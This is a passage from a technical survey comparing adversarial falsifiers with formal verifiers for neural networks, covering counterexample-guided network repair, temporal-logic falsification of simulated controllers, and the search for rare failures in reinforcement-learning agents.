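The computation a search needs also depends on how close the property is to failing. Wang and colleagues used ten images to test DAVE, a network that steers a car from camera images. The steering angle had to change by less than 30 degrees when every pixel changed by up to a given radius.

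| Radius | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided after an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| 5 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| 8 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The hardest cases are at intermediate radii, where the region is too wide for an easy proof but counterexamples are still rare. Attacks succeed more easily as the radius grows, because a wider region contains every counterexample in the smaller one and usually more.

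Two networks that compute the same function can also differ in how hard they are to verify. ReluSplitter, a tool that Kaulen and colleagues describe, rewrites a network without changing its outputs, so that neurons whose state was fixed within the region can now switch, which gives the verifier more neurons to split. A search that uses only the outputs would try the same inputs and get the same results on both versions, apart from rounding, but each pass through the rewritten network would take slightly more computation.

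### Six falsifiers against five verifiers

Shriver and colleagues compared falsifiers with verifiers on general properties in 2021. They used DNNF to run five label attacks as falsifiers: FGSM, the basic iterative method (BIM), PGD, DeepFool and L-BFGS. The sixth falsifier was TensorFuzz, a coverage-guided fuzzer, with a check that recognised violations. For verifiers, they used Reluplex, Planet, ERAN and Neurify, and considered ReluDiff for comparisons between networks.

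Each job had up to eight processor cores, 64 gigabytes of memory and one hour. The attacks ran with their default settings. PGD restarted until it succeeded or the hour was up, while the other four attacks ran only once. There were five benchmarks:

- ACAS Xu, with 37 problems left after the removal of those known to have no counterexample
- DAVE, with 50 limits on steering near given images, each applied to a network of 10,277 neurons and one of 82,669
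- two digit classifiers, with ten rules each about which two of three class scores must be closest together
- DroNet, with ten rules that limit steering when the collision probability is in a given range
- a pair of image classifiers, with 291 rules that require them to agree.

On DAVE, the falsifiers together found violations in 82 of the 100 problems, including all 33 that the verifiers found. BIM found 74, PGD 73 and FGSM 69. PGD did no better than BIM, even with up to an hour of restarts. FGSM came close to the best result with a single gradient per disjunct, so many of these properties must have been easy to violate.

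PGD and BIM found violations of all ten rules on DroNet. None of the verifiers could run on it because they didn't support its residual connections, which carry values past some of the layers. The verifiers couldn't run on the paired classifiers either. PGD found the most violations there, but BIM, DeepFool and TensorFuzz each found at least one that no other method did.

The verifiers did best on ACAS Xu, where Neurify was often faster than the falsifiers, though the falsifiers found three violations that the verifiers missed. On the digit classifiers, the verifiers found 17 violations, while BIM, PGD and TensorFuzz each found all 20.

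Those 20 rules are an easy test for a search. If the three class scores in a rule were unrelated, a random image would break the rule about two-thirds of the time.

TensorFuzz did better than every other falsifier on ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, but found nothing on DAVE, which has 30,000. Shriver and colleagues suggest that random changes cannot cover so large an input space. The number of inputs can't be the whole explanation, since TensorFuzz also found counterexamples to every rule for the digit classifiers, which have 784 inputs. The share of the input region that violates the rule also matters.

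The falsifiers' median time to find a violation was 20.2 seconds on the small DAVE network and 20.7 seconds on the large one, which has eight times as many neurons. Across all benchmarks and falsifiers, the median was 16 seconds. Computing a gradient through either DAVE network should take well under a second, so most of the 20 seconds was probably spent rewriting the property, loading software and building the model. That fixed overhead would hide a large increase in the time per pass, so the similar medians are weak evidence about how long searches would take on networks hundreds of times larger.

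The medians also cover only successful searches. DeepFool found 44 violations on the small network and none on the large one, so it does not contribute to the second median. Shriver and colleagues suspect that its default settings caused the failure.

The verifiers' totals depend heavily on Neurify. It found all 33 violations the verifiers reported on DAVE. These were on the small network, and it ran out of memory on the large one. Reluplex found violations only on ACAS Xu. Planet and ERAN found none on any benchmark. Planet crashed on almost a fifth of the problems, and ERAN is designed to prove properties and can't produce counterexamples.

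Shriver and colleagues recommend running several falsifiers in parallel and stopping at the first success. They estimated the benefit by taking the fastest time for each problem from the tools' separate results. Running six tools at once would use six times the resources of a single tool until one of them succeeded.

All the verifiers date from 2017 to 2020, and default settings may have made the attacks less effective. The comparison clearly favours attacks over verifiers for networks that the verifiers of the time couldn't handle. It is less informative about rare violations, and it doesn't measure how much computation a search takes when there are no violations to find.

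### Directed sampling on ACAS Xu

Das and colleagues tested their directed sampling method, which repeatedly shrinks the search box, on a laptop processor. They ran it 100 times per problem with a limit of 60 seconds, and compared it with the verifiers Neurify and nnenum. Their tables list the 43 problems on which more than 90 of the 100 runs succeeded. The summary below groups those problems by the average number of samples directed sampling needed, with times in seconds.

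| Average samples | Problems | Directed sampling | nnenum | Neurify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.006–0.008 | 0.7 | 0.04–0.06 |
| 35–148 | 19 | 0.008–0.04 | 0.7–15 | 0.06–0.1 |
| 170–986 | 10 | 0.03–0.2 | 0.8–7 | 0.06–0.1 |
| 2,012–3,075 | 3 | 0.5–0.9 | 2–50 | 6, 55 and a timeout |
| 10,959–69,740 | 5 | 2–19 | 0.1–29 | 6–33 and a timeout |

Directed sampling was faster than both verifiers on nearly every problem, often by a factor of ten or more. But the method draws 150 random inputs before it first shrinks the box, and on 25 of the 43 problems it needed fewer than 150 inputs on average to find a counterexample. On those problems, ordinary random sampling usually found the counterexample before the directed part began. On six of them, the first random input was a counterexample.

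Start-up time probably explains much of the gap on the easiest problems. nnenum took 0.7 seconds even where any random input would be a counterexample, and Kaulen and colleagues later measured its fixed overhead at 0.9 seconds on other hardware. However, its time of 0.1 seconds on property 8 doesn't fit this explanation. On the five hardest problems, nnenum was faster than directed sampling on two, slower on two and tied on one.

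The tables leave out the problems on which the method often failed. The competition uses the same ACAS Xu properties and networks, and its tools have found 47 violations, four more than the tables list. One of the four is probably the violation of property 7, which Das and colleagues report finding but leave out of the tables. They also write that 43 networks violate property 2. Adding their other findings to those 43 would give 51 violations, so 43 is probably a mistake for the total number of problems in the tables.

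The hardest listed problem took 69,740 samples and 19 seconds, or about 0.27 milliseconds per sample. The multiplications in one pass through the network should take only a few microseconds, so most of that time was probably overhead. A program that ran the samples in large batches could be much faster.

### The price of finding nothing

A falsifier can stop early only if it finds a counterexample. Das and colleagues needed 4.5 hours to test all ten properties on all 45 ACAS Xu networks. The average times for the 43 listed problems add up to about 42 seconds, so nearly all of the 4.5 hours was spent on the other 407 problems, most of which presumably have no counterexamples or only rare ones.

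A verifier can also stop early when it proves that no counterexample exists. *Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise* (2026) compares PGD with two verifier-based methods on networks that encode and decode transmitted data. PGD finished almost immediately when it found a counterexample, but otherwise ran for the full 60 seconds. Its median time was around 60 seconds, compared with about 10 and 12 seconds for the verifier-based methods.

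The attack needs less computation than the verifier when violations are common, but the verifier can need less when most properties hold and are easy to prove. Limiting the attack to a fixed number of steps and restarts would also make it stop sooner, but it could miss more counterexamples.

### Current tools and hardware

Verifiers have become far faster since Reluplex. On ACAS Xu property 1, Reluplex ran for more than five days in total without settling every network. Neurify took less than eight minutes in 2018. In the 2025 competition, three verifiers each decided all 186 ACAS Xu queries, with a limit of 116 seconds per query. One of them, nnenum, ran without a graphics processor.

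Time limits have shrunk from the hour per problem that Shriver and colleagues allowed to an average of about two and a half minutes in the 2026 competition. Most of the competing verifiers ran on a machine with a graphics processor. SobolBox, a falsifier based on sampling, ran instead on a similarly priced machine with 64 processor cores.

In 2025, SobolBox found 43 of the 47 ACAS Xu violations but only 215 of the 647 violations on the sentence classifiers, which have 30 inputs. The basic PGD search in the 2026 competition missed some violations on ACAS Xu but none of the known ones on the sentence classifiers. The two tools ran in different years and on slightly different sets of sentence queries, but the pattern agrees with the 2021 study, where fuzzing did best on ACAS Xu and gradient attacks did best on DAVE. Sampling is competitive when there are few inputs, even if the region is wide,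 but gradients are usually worth the extra computation when there are more.

SobolBox also has a hard limit. Its sampling scheme works for at most 21,201 inputs, so it can't be used on DroNet's 40,000 pixels.

The leading verifiers can now handle residual connections. Alpha-beta-CROWN, the 2025 winner, supports them, and that year it also decided all 18 queries on VGG-16. The VGG-16 results don't show that a verifier could now prove a rule like DroNet's, because those queries concern changes to a given image and DroNet's rule covers every possible image.

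*Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* applies both kinds of tool to networks trained to imitate physical systems, and finds neither kind consistently better. It excludes training time from its reported times because one network can be used to check many specifications. Someone checking a single specification would have to include that time, as well as the time spent simulating the system to collect training data.

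A verifier's calculations can also improve the attack. *Out of the Shadows* (2025) describes an attack that uses the sets of possible outputs the verifier already computes. In the first 50 iterations, it found counterexamples in 60.3 per cent more problems than FGSM. The comparison excludes running time by design, so the gain per second may be smaller or larger.

### Scope and cost of each method

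| Method | Properties it can search | Cost per property | What raises the cost most |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Labels near a given input; general rules with a new objective or a rewritten network | One gradient and one check per disjunct | The number of separate properties |
| PGD with restarts | The same as FGSM, over wider regions | Hundreds to 100,000 gradients | Restarts, disjuncts, and searches that find nothing |
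| Basin-hopping and SHGO | Any rule with a usable objective, with or without gradients | One local search per hop or promising sample | The number of local minima; the number of inputs if there are no gradients |
| Directed sampling | Comparisons joined by "and" and "or", over a box | 1 to 70,000 passes on ACAS Xu problems it usually solved | Rare counterexamples |
| Coverage-guided fuzzing | Any rule that a program can check | As many passes as the time limit allows | Many inputs combined with rare counterexamples |
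| Verifier | Rules and layer types that the tool supports; it can also prove them | One bound calculation per subproblem, with up to twice as many subproblems after each round of splits | Neurons that can switch within the region, and properties close to failing |

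## Using counterexamples to repair a network

*Repair* means changing a network's weights so that it satisfies its specification, while changing its ordinary performance as little as possible. Counterexample-guided repair starts by correcting the network on a short list of inputs where it has failed, then adds new failures to the list and repeats until no search or verifier finds another.

### The repair loop

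SpecRepair, the tool by Bauer-Marquart and colleagues, works as follows:

1. Search for a counterexample to each property by minimising the satisfaction function, which is negative when the network breaks the rule.
2. Resume training on the original data, with an added penalty for each counterexample. Every penalty starts with a weight of 1.
3. Run the retrained network on the counterexamples. If any still break the rule, double the weights of their penalties and train again.
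4. Search the new network, since retraining may have left or created other violations. If the search finds one, return to step 2.
5. If the search finds nothing, call a verifier. A proof completes the repair, and a counterexample that the search missed leads back to step 2. SpecRepair gives up if the verifier answers "unknown" or time runs out.

The loss in steps 2 and 3 is

λ'(θ) = λ(θ) + μ_1·max(0, −f_1(θ)) + ... + μ_v·max(0, −f_v(θ)).

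Here θ stands for the network's weights, λ is the original training loss, μ_i is the penalty weight of counterexample i, and f_i(θ) is the satisfaction function at that counterexample. A counterexample that no longer breaks the rule adds no penalty.

Suppose the toy drone's steering must never exceed 1.5, and training can change only one weight, w, in y1 = w·h1 + h2 + 0.1. The weight starts at 2, and (w − 2)² stands in for the original loss. The search finds the corner (1, 0), where the steering is w + 0.1, so the penalised loss is

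(w − 2)² + μ·max(0, w − 1.4).

With μ = 1, the minimum is at w = 1.5, and the steering is 1.6, which is still too high. Doubling μ to 2 moves the minimum to w = 1.4, where the steering at the corner is exactly 1.5 and the limit holds across the whole square.

A repair can go wrong with the drone's full rule, which limits steering only when the estimated collision risk is at most 0.1. At (1, 0), the steering is 0.6 over its limit, but the estimated risk is only 0.1 below the threshold for lifting that limit. The satisfaction function depends on the smaller gap, so the penalty pushes the network to raise its risk estimate. The network could then satisfy the rule by overestimating the risk. The original loss discourages this, but only if the training data contain similar inputs.

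### SpecRepair on ACAS Xu

Bauer-Marquart and colleagues attempted 36 repairs of the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, with a limit of three hours each. Of these, 33 concerned property 2, which forbids "clear of conflict" from having the highest score when the intruder is distant and slow. The other three concerned property 7, property 8 and a combination of five properties. The training data are not public, so the team sampled inputs uniformly and treated the original network's scores as correct. Agreement is the share of sampled inputs on which the repaired network gives the same advice as the original.

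These figures come from the paper's main results table:

| Tool | Repaired | Median agreement | Median of the average change in scores | Median total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecRepair | 28 | 99.5% | 0.1 | 573.2 s |
| nRepair | 29 | 87.6% | 1,996.1 | 10.0 s |
| DL2 | 3 | 93.4% | 6.03 | 10,840.7 s |

nRepair sends inputs that break the rule to a copy of the network with modified weights. It was much faster than SpecRepair and repaired one more instance, but it changed the network's behaviour far more, because it tries to preserve the label and ignores the scores. DL2 trains with a logical loss but has no verifier to tell it when to stop. A fourth tool, which uses a verifier to compute the weight changes directly, ran out of time on every instance.

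All the successful repairs were of property 2, where preserving the network's advice is easy. The system follows the advisory with the lowest score, and property 2 restricts which advisory has the highest, so a perfect repair need not change any advice. Property 8 restricts the advice itself, and none of the tools repaired it.

Looking only at the median also misses one bad result. SpecRepair's version of one network agreed with the original on only 14.5 per cent of inputs, although its scores had changed by just 0.15 on average. Boetius and colleagues later got the same 14.5 per cent with SpecRepair's search, but 99.5 per cent when a verifier supplied all the counterexamples. Perhaps two advisories have almost equal scores on most of that network's inputs, so a small change reverses their order. A proof of property 2 would not reveal the low agreement, so the user has to check agreement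 separately.

A second table, in the paper's appendix, divides SpecRepair's time into phases. The medians are 6.5 seconds for search, 13.0 for retraining and 264.7 for verification. The median total is 299.6 seconds, about half the figure in the main table, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Both tables' captions also refer to 35 instances, while the text and the list of individual results have 36.

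According to the phase table, verification took almost 90% of the running time, even though SpecRepair typically calls its verifier, ERAN, only once. The best tools in the 2025 competition were faster on the original networks, but repaired networks may be easier or harder to verify.

On a digit classifier, by contrast, retraining took most of the time. Each repair had to make the network robust around one image, and the median repair took 1.8 seconds for search, 0.8 for verification and 161.1 for retraining. SpecRepair succeeded on all 100 images, and median test accuracy fell from 97.8 to 96.0 per cent. It also repaired the network for ten images at once in all ten attempts, and for 25 at once in three of four, while nRepair failed whenever a repair involved more than one image.

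### The first counterexample or the worst

A search can stop at the first violation it finds or continue until it finds the worst one. Suppose the search in the toy network stops at (0.9, 0.1), where the steering is 1.7. Lowering w to 1.75 removes this violation but leaves the steering at 1.85 in the corner, so the loop needs another round, whereas it needed only one when it started from the corner.

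Bauer-Marquart and colleagues found that the worst counterexamples led to more successful repairs, though they give no figures for the comparison. Boetius and colleagues add a theoretical reason to prefer them, which is that a loop that accepts any counterexample may never end. Their example is a network with one weight:

N(x) = θ − x, where N(x) must be at least 0 for every x from 0 to 1.

Retraining keeps θ as close to 0 as the known counterexamples permit. The correct value is θ = 1, and retraining reaches it in one round if the search returns the worst counterexample, x = 1. But suppose the search returns 1/2 − 1/(k + 2) in round k, which gives 1/6, 1/4, 3/10 and so on. Each of these is a real counterexample because it is larger than the current θ, and retraining raises θ just enough to remove it. The weight therefore approaches 1/2 and never reaches 1.

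This requires a very unlucky search and a retraining step that never overshoots. A small safety margin prevents it. If retraining must make the output at least 0.0001 at each counterexample, θ rises by more than 0.0001 per round and reaches 1 within 10,000 rounds. Boetius and colleagues used a margin of this size in their experiments.

Those experiments compared two modes of ERAN, one that stops at the first counterexample and one that continues until it finds the worst. On the larger networks (the ACAS Xu networks and a digit classifier), stopping early usually made the whole repair faster. Using the worst counterexample often reduced the number of repair rounds, but the extra search took longer than the rounds it saved. On two kinds of smaller network, the total repair times rarely differed by more than 30 seconds.

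| Networks | Repaired with the first counterexample | Repaired with the worst |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, property 2 | 100% | 82.5% |
| Digit classifier | 100% | 96% |
| Database index | 92% | 92% |
| Particle collisions | 90% | 90% |

The missing repairs in the first two rows are timeouts. Where both modes succeeded, the repaired networks were about equally accurate.

These results don't necessarily contradict those of Bauer-Marquart and colleagues. Their heuristic optimiser can find a worse violation with little extra computation, whereas ERAN has to search exhaustively to prove that a counterexample is the worst. A severe counterexample is useful if it can be found quickly, but it doesn't justify hours of computation.

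Boetius and colleagues also tested fast falsifiers, calling the verifier only once the falsifier found no more counterexamples. On the digit classifier, the basic iterative method (BIM) was about ten times faster than the verifier that stopped early, and it sometimes found worse violations. Repair with BIM was fastest in 70 per cent of cases, and repair with the verifier alone in 26 per cent. On ACAS Xu, where BIM generally fails, SpecRepair's own search was also about ten times faster than the verifier, but the whole repair sped up by less. The search's counterexamples sometimes led to more rounds of retraining or to networks that took the verifier longer to check.

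### Does the loop always end?

If the loop ends, and each round finds the best weights for the counterexamples collected so far, the result is the best possible repair. Boetius and colleagues prove that the loop ends for some simple models if the search always returns the worst counterexample. For a linear model with a linear rule, the worst counterexample is always at a corner of the input region. The number of corners is finite, so the search must eventually return one where retraining has already removed the violation, and the loop ends. A similar argument covers single ReLU neurons.

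This also makes the loop unnecessary for linear models, because a solver can impose the rule at every corner from the start. Boetius and colleagues did this for linear models that look up records in a database, with a permitted error of 100 positions. This method produced models that met the specification in 72 per cent of cases, compared with 58 per cent for SpecRepair.

With an unbounded input region, the loop can run forever even if it always uses the worst counterexample. One example has the rule

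ReLU(θ − x) + ReLU(−θ) ≥ 1 for every real number x.

Setting θ to −1 satisfies it. But if the original loss is lower for positive values of θ, the search keeps returning an x at least as large as θ, and retraining keeps moving θ to at least x + 1, so the weight grows without limit, away from the solution.

Boetius and colleagues leave open the case that matters most in practice, where an ordinary network has a bounded input region and each round of repair uses the worst counterexample. The argument about corners doesn't apply here, because the worst counterexample can lie anywhere inside the region and can move whenever the weights change. The runaway example doesn't apply either, because the counterexamples can't grow without bound.

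The repair loop is guaranteed to end in a modified version of the problem that requires a safety margin. Suppose that retraining always makes f at least δ at every counterexample found so far, and that the weights stay bounded, so that f never changes by more than L times the distance between two inputs. A new counterexample, where f is negative, must then be more than δ/L from all the earlier ones. Only finitely many such points fit in a bounded region, so the loop must end, whichever counterexamples the search returns. The number of rounds could still be extremely large, and in practice retraining sometimes fails.

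In their experiments, Boetius and colleagues saw no sign of a repair loop that would run forever. Repairs failed because they hit the time limit or because retraining could not remove the known counterexamples.

Repair may also be harder than verification in theory. Verification means checking whether any input breaks the rule, while repair means checking whether there are weights for which no input does. Wurm shows that if the changed weights can take only finitely many values, repair lies in the complexity class one level above NP. If they can be any real numbers, the only known bound is a class that also allows products of unknowns, which arise because weights in successive layers are multiplied together. Wurm conjectures that each version of the problem is among the hardest in its class. Many tools search over continuous weights and then round them. Rounding can undo a repair, so the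 final proof should use the rounded weights.

### Repairing whole regions

Newer methods try to correct whole regions of inputs. Some older methods also did this, by holding constant which ReLUs are on and solving for new weights, but the calculations became very large. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis and Property Refinement* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that one such method needed more than 10,000 seconds and 200 gigabytes of memory for a region with 16 dimensions.

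Their own tool, ProRepair, still starts from counterexamples. It uses them to find a box of hidden-layer values from which the later layers produce a permitted output, then adjusts the earlier layers to bring the hidden values into that box. If a verifier can't prove the property for a region, ProRepair splits the region and repeats the process on the parts. In a test on violated safety properties, it repaired all 36 networks, while the best earlier method in the comparison repaired eight. The test compared ProRepair with other methods that guarantee their repairs. The paper's overview of those methods doesn't include SpecRepair, so the result doesn't show how ProRepair and SpecRepair would compare on the same instances.

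*Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) also splits a region when the first repair fails, but it repairs the network by adding small patches. *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation* (Tao and Thakur, 2024) edits networks from the verification competition, without a counterexample loop, so that they provably satisfy properties they had violated.

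Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026) object in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* that retraining on unfair pairs corrects only the pairs in the sample. Their tool, ProF, starts with a person whom the network treats unfairly and bounds the hidden-layer values for everyone who differs from that person mainly in protected attributes such as sex or age. It retrains the early layers to narrow those bounds, then solves for a final layer that gives the whole group the same decision. Across the full datasets, ProF reduced unfairness by 95.93 per cent on average, compared with 71.44 per cent for the best competing method. The proof covers only the groups used in the repair, and the improvement for everyone else was measured experimentally.

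These methods make a final proof more attainable, but they don't settle whether the original loop terminates. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) still cite Boetius and colleagues when they write that repair by fine-tuning isn't guaranteed to terminate. They obtain a guarantee by using a different kind of controller, which divides its inputs into finitely many cells and assigns one action to each. A repair changes the action in particular cells and leaves the rest of the controller unchanged. Because there are finitely many cells and actions, there are only finitely many possible repairs, and Kresse and colleagues prove that their procedure always stops, though it may return "unknown".

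## Controllers whose safety depends on a sequence of actions

Each action a controller takes changes the input it receives next, so the safety of a car or an aircraft depends on its *trajectory*, the series of states it passes through. A single odd output may do no harm, because the controller can correct it a moment later. A sequence of individually reasonable outputs can also be unsafe. For example, if a network alternates between advising left and right turns, the aircraft may fly straight at the intruder, although keeping to either turn would have avoided it.

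Most research on ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, checks single outputs. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, argue that because the system's purpose is to avoid collisions, the analysis should cover the network together with the aircraft it steers, as a *closed loop*. They tried to prove an approximate version of the system safe by rounding the aircraft's state to a grid and working backwards from unsafe states. When the proof failed, they refined the grid until they found counterexamples in which the original system, without rounding, also collides.

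### Scoring a trajectory

Engineers often write rules about trajectories in *signal temporal logic* (STL), which adds time to ordinary comparisons. For a car that follows another car for four seconds, the rule "the distance always stays above 5 metres" is

always[0,4] (d > 5).

The score applies the minimum used for "and" to moments in time, since "always" requires the comparison to hold at every moment:

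score = min over t from 0 to 4 of (d(t) − 5).

Suppose a simulator records the distance once a second:

| Time in seconds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance in metres | 12 | 9 | 6.5 | 7 | 10 |
| Margin above 5 metres | 7 | 4 | 1.5 | 2 | 5 |

The score is 1.5, so the car obeys the rule. If the car in front brakes harder and the distances become 12, 8, 4.5, 6 and 9, the score is −0.5 and the trajectory is a counterexample. Researchers call this score the trajectory's "robustness", a confusing name because the score doesn't measure whether a label changes.

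The operator "eventually" takes the maximum over time, and rules can combine the two. For example, an engineer may accept a brief dip below 8 metres but not one that lasts for two consecutive readings. The distance must then exceed 8 metres at each reading or one second later, except at the last reading, which has no successor. For the distances in the table, the larger margin in each successive pair is 4, 1, −1 and 2. The smallest is −1, so the trajectory breaks the rule at seconds 2 and 3.

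A score computed from separate readings of a signal can be wrong because it misses what happens between them. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual competition for tools that search for counterexamples. The organisers could not confirm some counterexamples from one entrant, FalCAuN, which checks rules at discrete times. If a rule requires a signal to eventually reach some level, a check of this kind can report a violation even though the signal reached that level between two readings.

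### The search loop

The search needs a finite list of numbers to vary, so the tester describes each run by its starting state and by the values of any outside inputs, such as another car's braking, at a few *control points* in time. The loop then has four steps:

1. Choose a starting state and a value for each control point.
2. Simulate the whole run, filling in the inputs between the control points.
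3. Compute the score. If it is negative, stop and report the run.
4. Otherwise, give the score to an optimiser, which proposes the next run.

Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, work through an example from the competition, a simulated car with an automatic gearbox. The rule, AT1, requires the speed to stay at or below 120 for the first 20 seconds. Seven throttle values and three brake values, spread evenly over 50 seconds, describe each run.

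With full throttle at the first three control points, none afterwards and no braking, the car reaches 119.6 at 20 seconds, and the score is about 0.4. It passes 120 soon afterwards, when the rule no longer applies. With full throttle throughout, it reaches 120.2 at 20 seconds, and the score is about −0.2. The fourth throttle point is at 25 seconds, outside the rule's window, but setting it to zero lowers the speed at 20 seconds because the simulator starts reducing the throttle towards it after about 17 seconds.

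Each step of this search can take far longer than a pass through a small network. At 20 seconds per simulation, the competition's limit of 1,500 simulations would take more than eight hours. ARIsTEO, another entrant, is designed for models that need hours for a single run. Longer simulated periods also tend to need more control points. In a benchmark with a line of five cars, the throttle and brake of the first car can each change every 5 seconds for 100 seconds, so the search must choose 40 numbers.

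Many simulators don't supply gradients. Where they do, the gradients can be misleading over a long run. If each step enlarges a small difference by 10 per cent, 100 steps enlarge it almost 14,000 times, so the gradient is accurate only for minute changes to the starting conditions. The score can also be flat. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues found that rules about a car's gear give scores that stay at fixed levels, because a gear is a whole number.

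In return, the search tests only states that the system can reach in simulation, and it lets the controller recover from a bad output. Engineers can replay a counterexample and see the harm. A simulated collision is harder to dismiss than the violations of ACAS Xu property 2, which turned out to be acceptable behaviour, but the collision might not happen in the real system if the simulator is inaccurate.

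### Attacking a network that imitates the system

One way to run fewer simulations is to train a *surrogate*, a model that imitates the system, and search the surrogate for counterexamples instead. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* describes FlexiFal, a tool that does this with either a neural network or a decision tree.

For the network version, the developers simulate random runs and record the state at each time step. They then train a ReLU network that takes the starting state, the outside inputs and a time t, and outputs the state at time t. Because time is an input, the rule "never enter this unsafe region within 10 seconds" becomes a property of a single network output, with t anywhere from 0 to 10. DNNF can rewrite that property for label attacks such as PGD. FlexiFal simulates every candidate on the original system before reporting it as a counterexample.

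The tests covered 37 rules for systems including water tanks, a bouncing ball, adaptive cruise control, an F-16's ground-avoidance system, an automatic gearbox and an engine's fuel control. The largest training sets held more than 33 million recorded states, and training took between 0.1 and 4.3 hours per system.

The network version found counterexamples for 14 of the 37 rules. It could not express 13 of the others because it handles only rules about entering an unsafe region, so it succeeded on 14 of the 24 rules it could express. With PGD, it succeeded in all ten runs on ten of those 14 rules. On AT1, it succeeded in only one run of ten.

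These rates may be inflated. The developers chose each network's size by trial and error, based on how often the search succeeded on a fixed set of rules. If the final test used the same rules, the developers chose the networks partly for doing well on that test.

An inaccurate surrogate can cause false alarms and missed violations. Suppose its predicted distances are off by up to half a metre and the minimum safe distance is 5 metres. A run whose true lowest distance is 5.3 metres may be predicted to reach 4.8, while a run that truly reaches 4.9 may be predicted to stay at 5.4, so the search passes over it. Simulating the first run reveals the false alarm, but the second run is never simulated, so its violation goes unnoticed. False alarms are also more common than the surrogate's average error suggests, because the optimiser minimises the predicted distance and so tends to end where the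 surrogate greatly underestimates the true one.

After a false alarm, FlexiFal removes that input from the search region and attacks again. This helps little if it removes only a single point, since the surrogate probably makes almost the same error at nearby inputs. On one rule about an oscillator, PGD produced up to five false candidates before a real one. The verifier nnenum produced up to nine, and found a real counterexample in only six of ten runs.

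The decision-tree version predicts the STL score directly, dividing the possible runs into groups with yes-or-no questions, such as whether a starting value is below 4.18. It picks the group with the lowest predicted score and simulates random runs from it. If none breaks the rule, it adds them to its data and builds a new tree. This version found counterexamples for 33 of the 37 rules, including 23 of the 24 that the network version could try. It was also usually faster. On one water-tank rule, it took about 2 seconds and PGD took 997, not counting the hours spent training the network.

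The developers count simulations only for the decision tree. For the competition rules it found violations of, it needed an average of 21 to 523 simulations, usually more than rival tools. It begins with a batch of random simulations, which may violate an easy rule before a tree is useful.

### Rare failures of trained agents

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, rewarding it for good results. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) showed in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* how easily random testing can miss a catastrophic failure. At the time, testers usually judged such agents by their average performance on random episodes. The researchers studied agents that drive a simulated car, where hitting a wall counts as failure, and agents that keep a simulated humanoid standing.

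The search has only a record of whether each episode failed, with no score to minimise. A good agent fails too rarely for its own failures to show a pattern, so the search uses a predictor trained on failures from earlier in training, when the agent was weaker. It draws many random starting conditions, runs the agent from the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeats until the agent fails. The table gives medians for five agents per task.

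| Cost of finding one failure | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing, episodes | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Guided search, episodes | 5 | 33 |
| Random testing, time | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Guided search, time including training the predictor | 6 minutes | 76 minutes |

The humanoid agent had trained for about 300,000 episodes, and even that many random tests would have more than a 5 per cent chance of finding no failures. A simpler method, replaying every start that had caused a failure in training, often beat random testing on the humanoid. For one agent, though, it found no failures because the agent had learned to handle those starts.

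The comparison doesn't include a search guided by a trajectory score. For the humanoid, the lowest head height in each episode could have served as the score, because a fall meant that the head dropped below a set height.

A counterexample shows that a system can fail, but not how often it will. Uesato and colleagues estimate the failure rate by testing risky starting conditions more often and giving their failures less weight. A predictor estimates the failure probability f of each start, and they test that start with probability √f. Suppose one start in 100 is icy, with f = 0.25, and the rest have f = 0.0001. They would test half of the icy starts and 1 per cent of the others, so about a third of the tests would take place on ice. Each failure on ice would then count as 0.03 of a failure and each failure elsewhere as 1.49, which restores the true proportions on average. In their driving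 experiments, they needed 750 episodes to be 95 per cent sure that an estimate was within a factor of three of the true rate, compared with 11,000 for random testing. However, if the predictor wrongly rates some dangerous starts as safe, a short test will usually underestimate the risk.

The method assumes that weak and strong agents fail in related ways. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked this in *DreamTest* by rerunning the final agents from starting states recorded during training. Roughly 60 per cent of the recorded failures no longer occurred in the parking and humanoid tasks, and nearly 40 per cent no longer occurred in a driving task. Old failures can therefore help locate states where the final agent might fail, but they are not reliable evidence that it will fail there.

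DreamTest's surrogate is a *world model*, which predicts an episode step by step, including the agent's own actions. For each candidate start, DreamTest generates several episodes with this model and averages their predicted chances of failure. Xu and colleagues allowed each method 50 real simulations and counted only failures at starts that had not already failed in training. The results below are averages over ten runs with the best search for each kind of surrogate.

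| Task | DreamTest | Best other surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Parking | 14.5 | 11.2 |
| Humanoid | 21.5 | 17.6 |
| Driving from camera images | 12.2 | 6.8 |

Random testing found 0.5 new failures in the parking task. The difference in the humanoid task could be due to chance. A starting state counted as new if any of its numbers differed after rounding to four decimal places, so Xu and colleagues also grouped the failures by how the episodes unfolded. DreamTest's failures covered the most groups in almost every comparison.

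*Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) presents a method that does not train a surrogate. By default, it concentrates its tests near the edges of the permitted range, and it ranked among the best of five methods at finding a first failure. Failures can also be used in training, much as in network repair. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) adds scenarios that break STL rules to those used to train a ship-steering agent.

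### The 2026 competition

Khandait and colleagues report on the 2026 competition, in which eight tools each ran ten times per rule. The organisers declared no winner. The table shows the average number of simulations in successful runs, for inputs that stay constant between control points. All ten runs succeeded unless otherwise noted.

| Rule | Random | FlexiFal | CRLFal | GLLMPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
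| AT1: the speed stays below 120 for 20 seconds | 0 of 10 runs | no result | 30.7 | 1 |
| AT53: after shifting into third gear, the car stays in it for 2.5 seconds | 1.5 | 75 | 13 | 1.7 |
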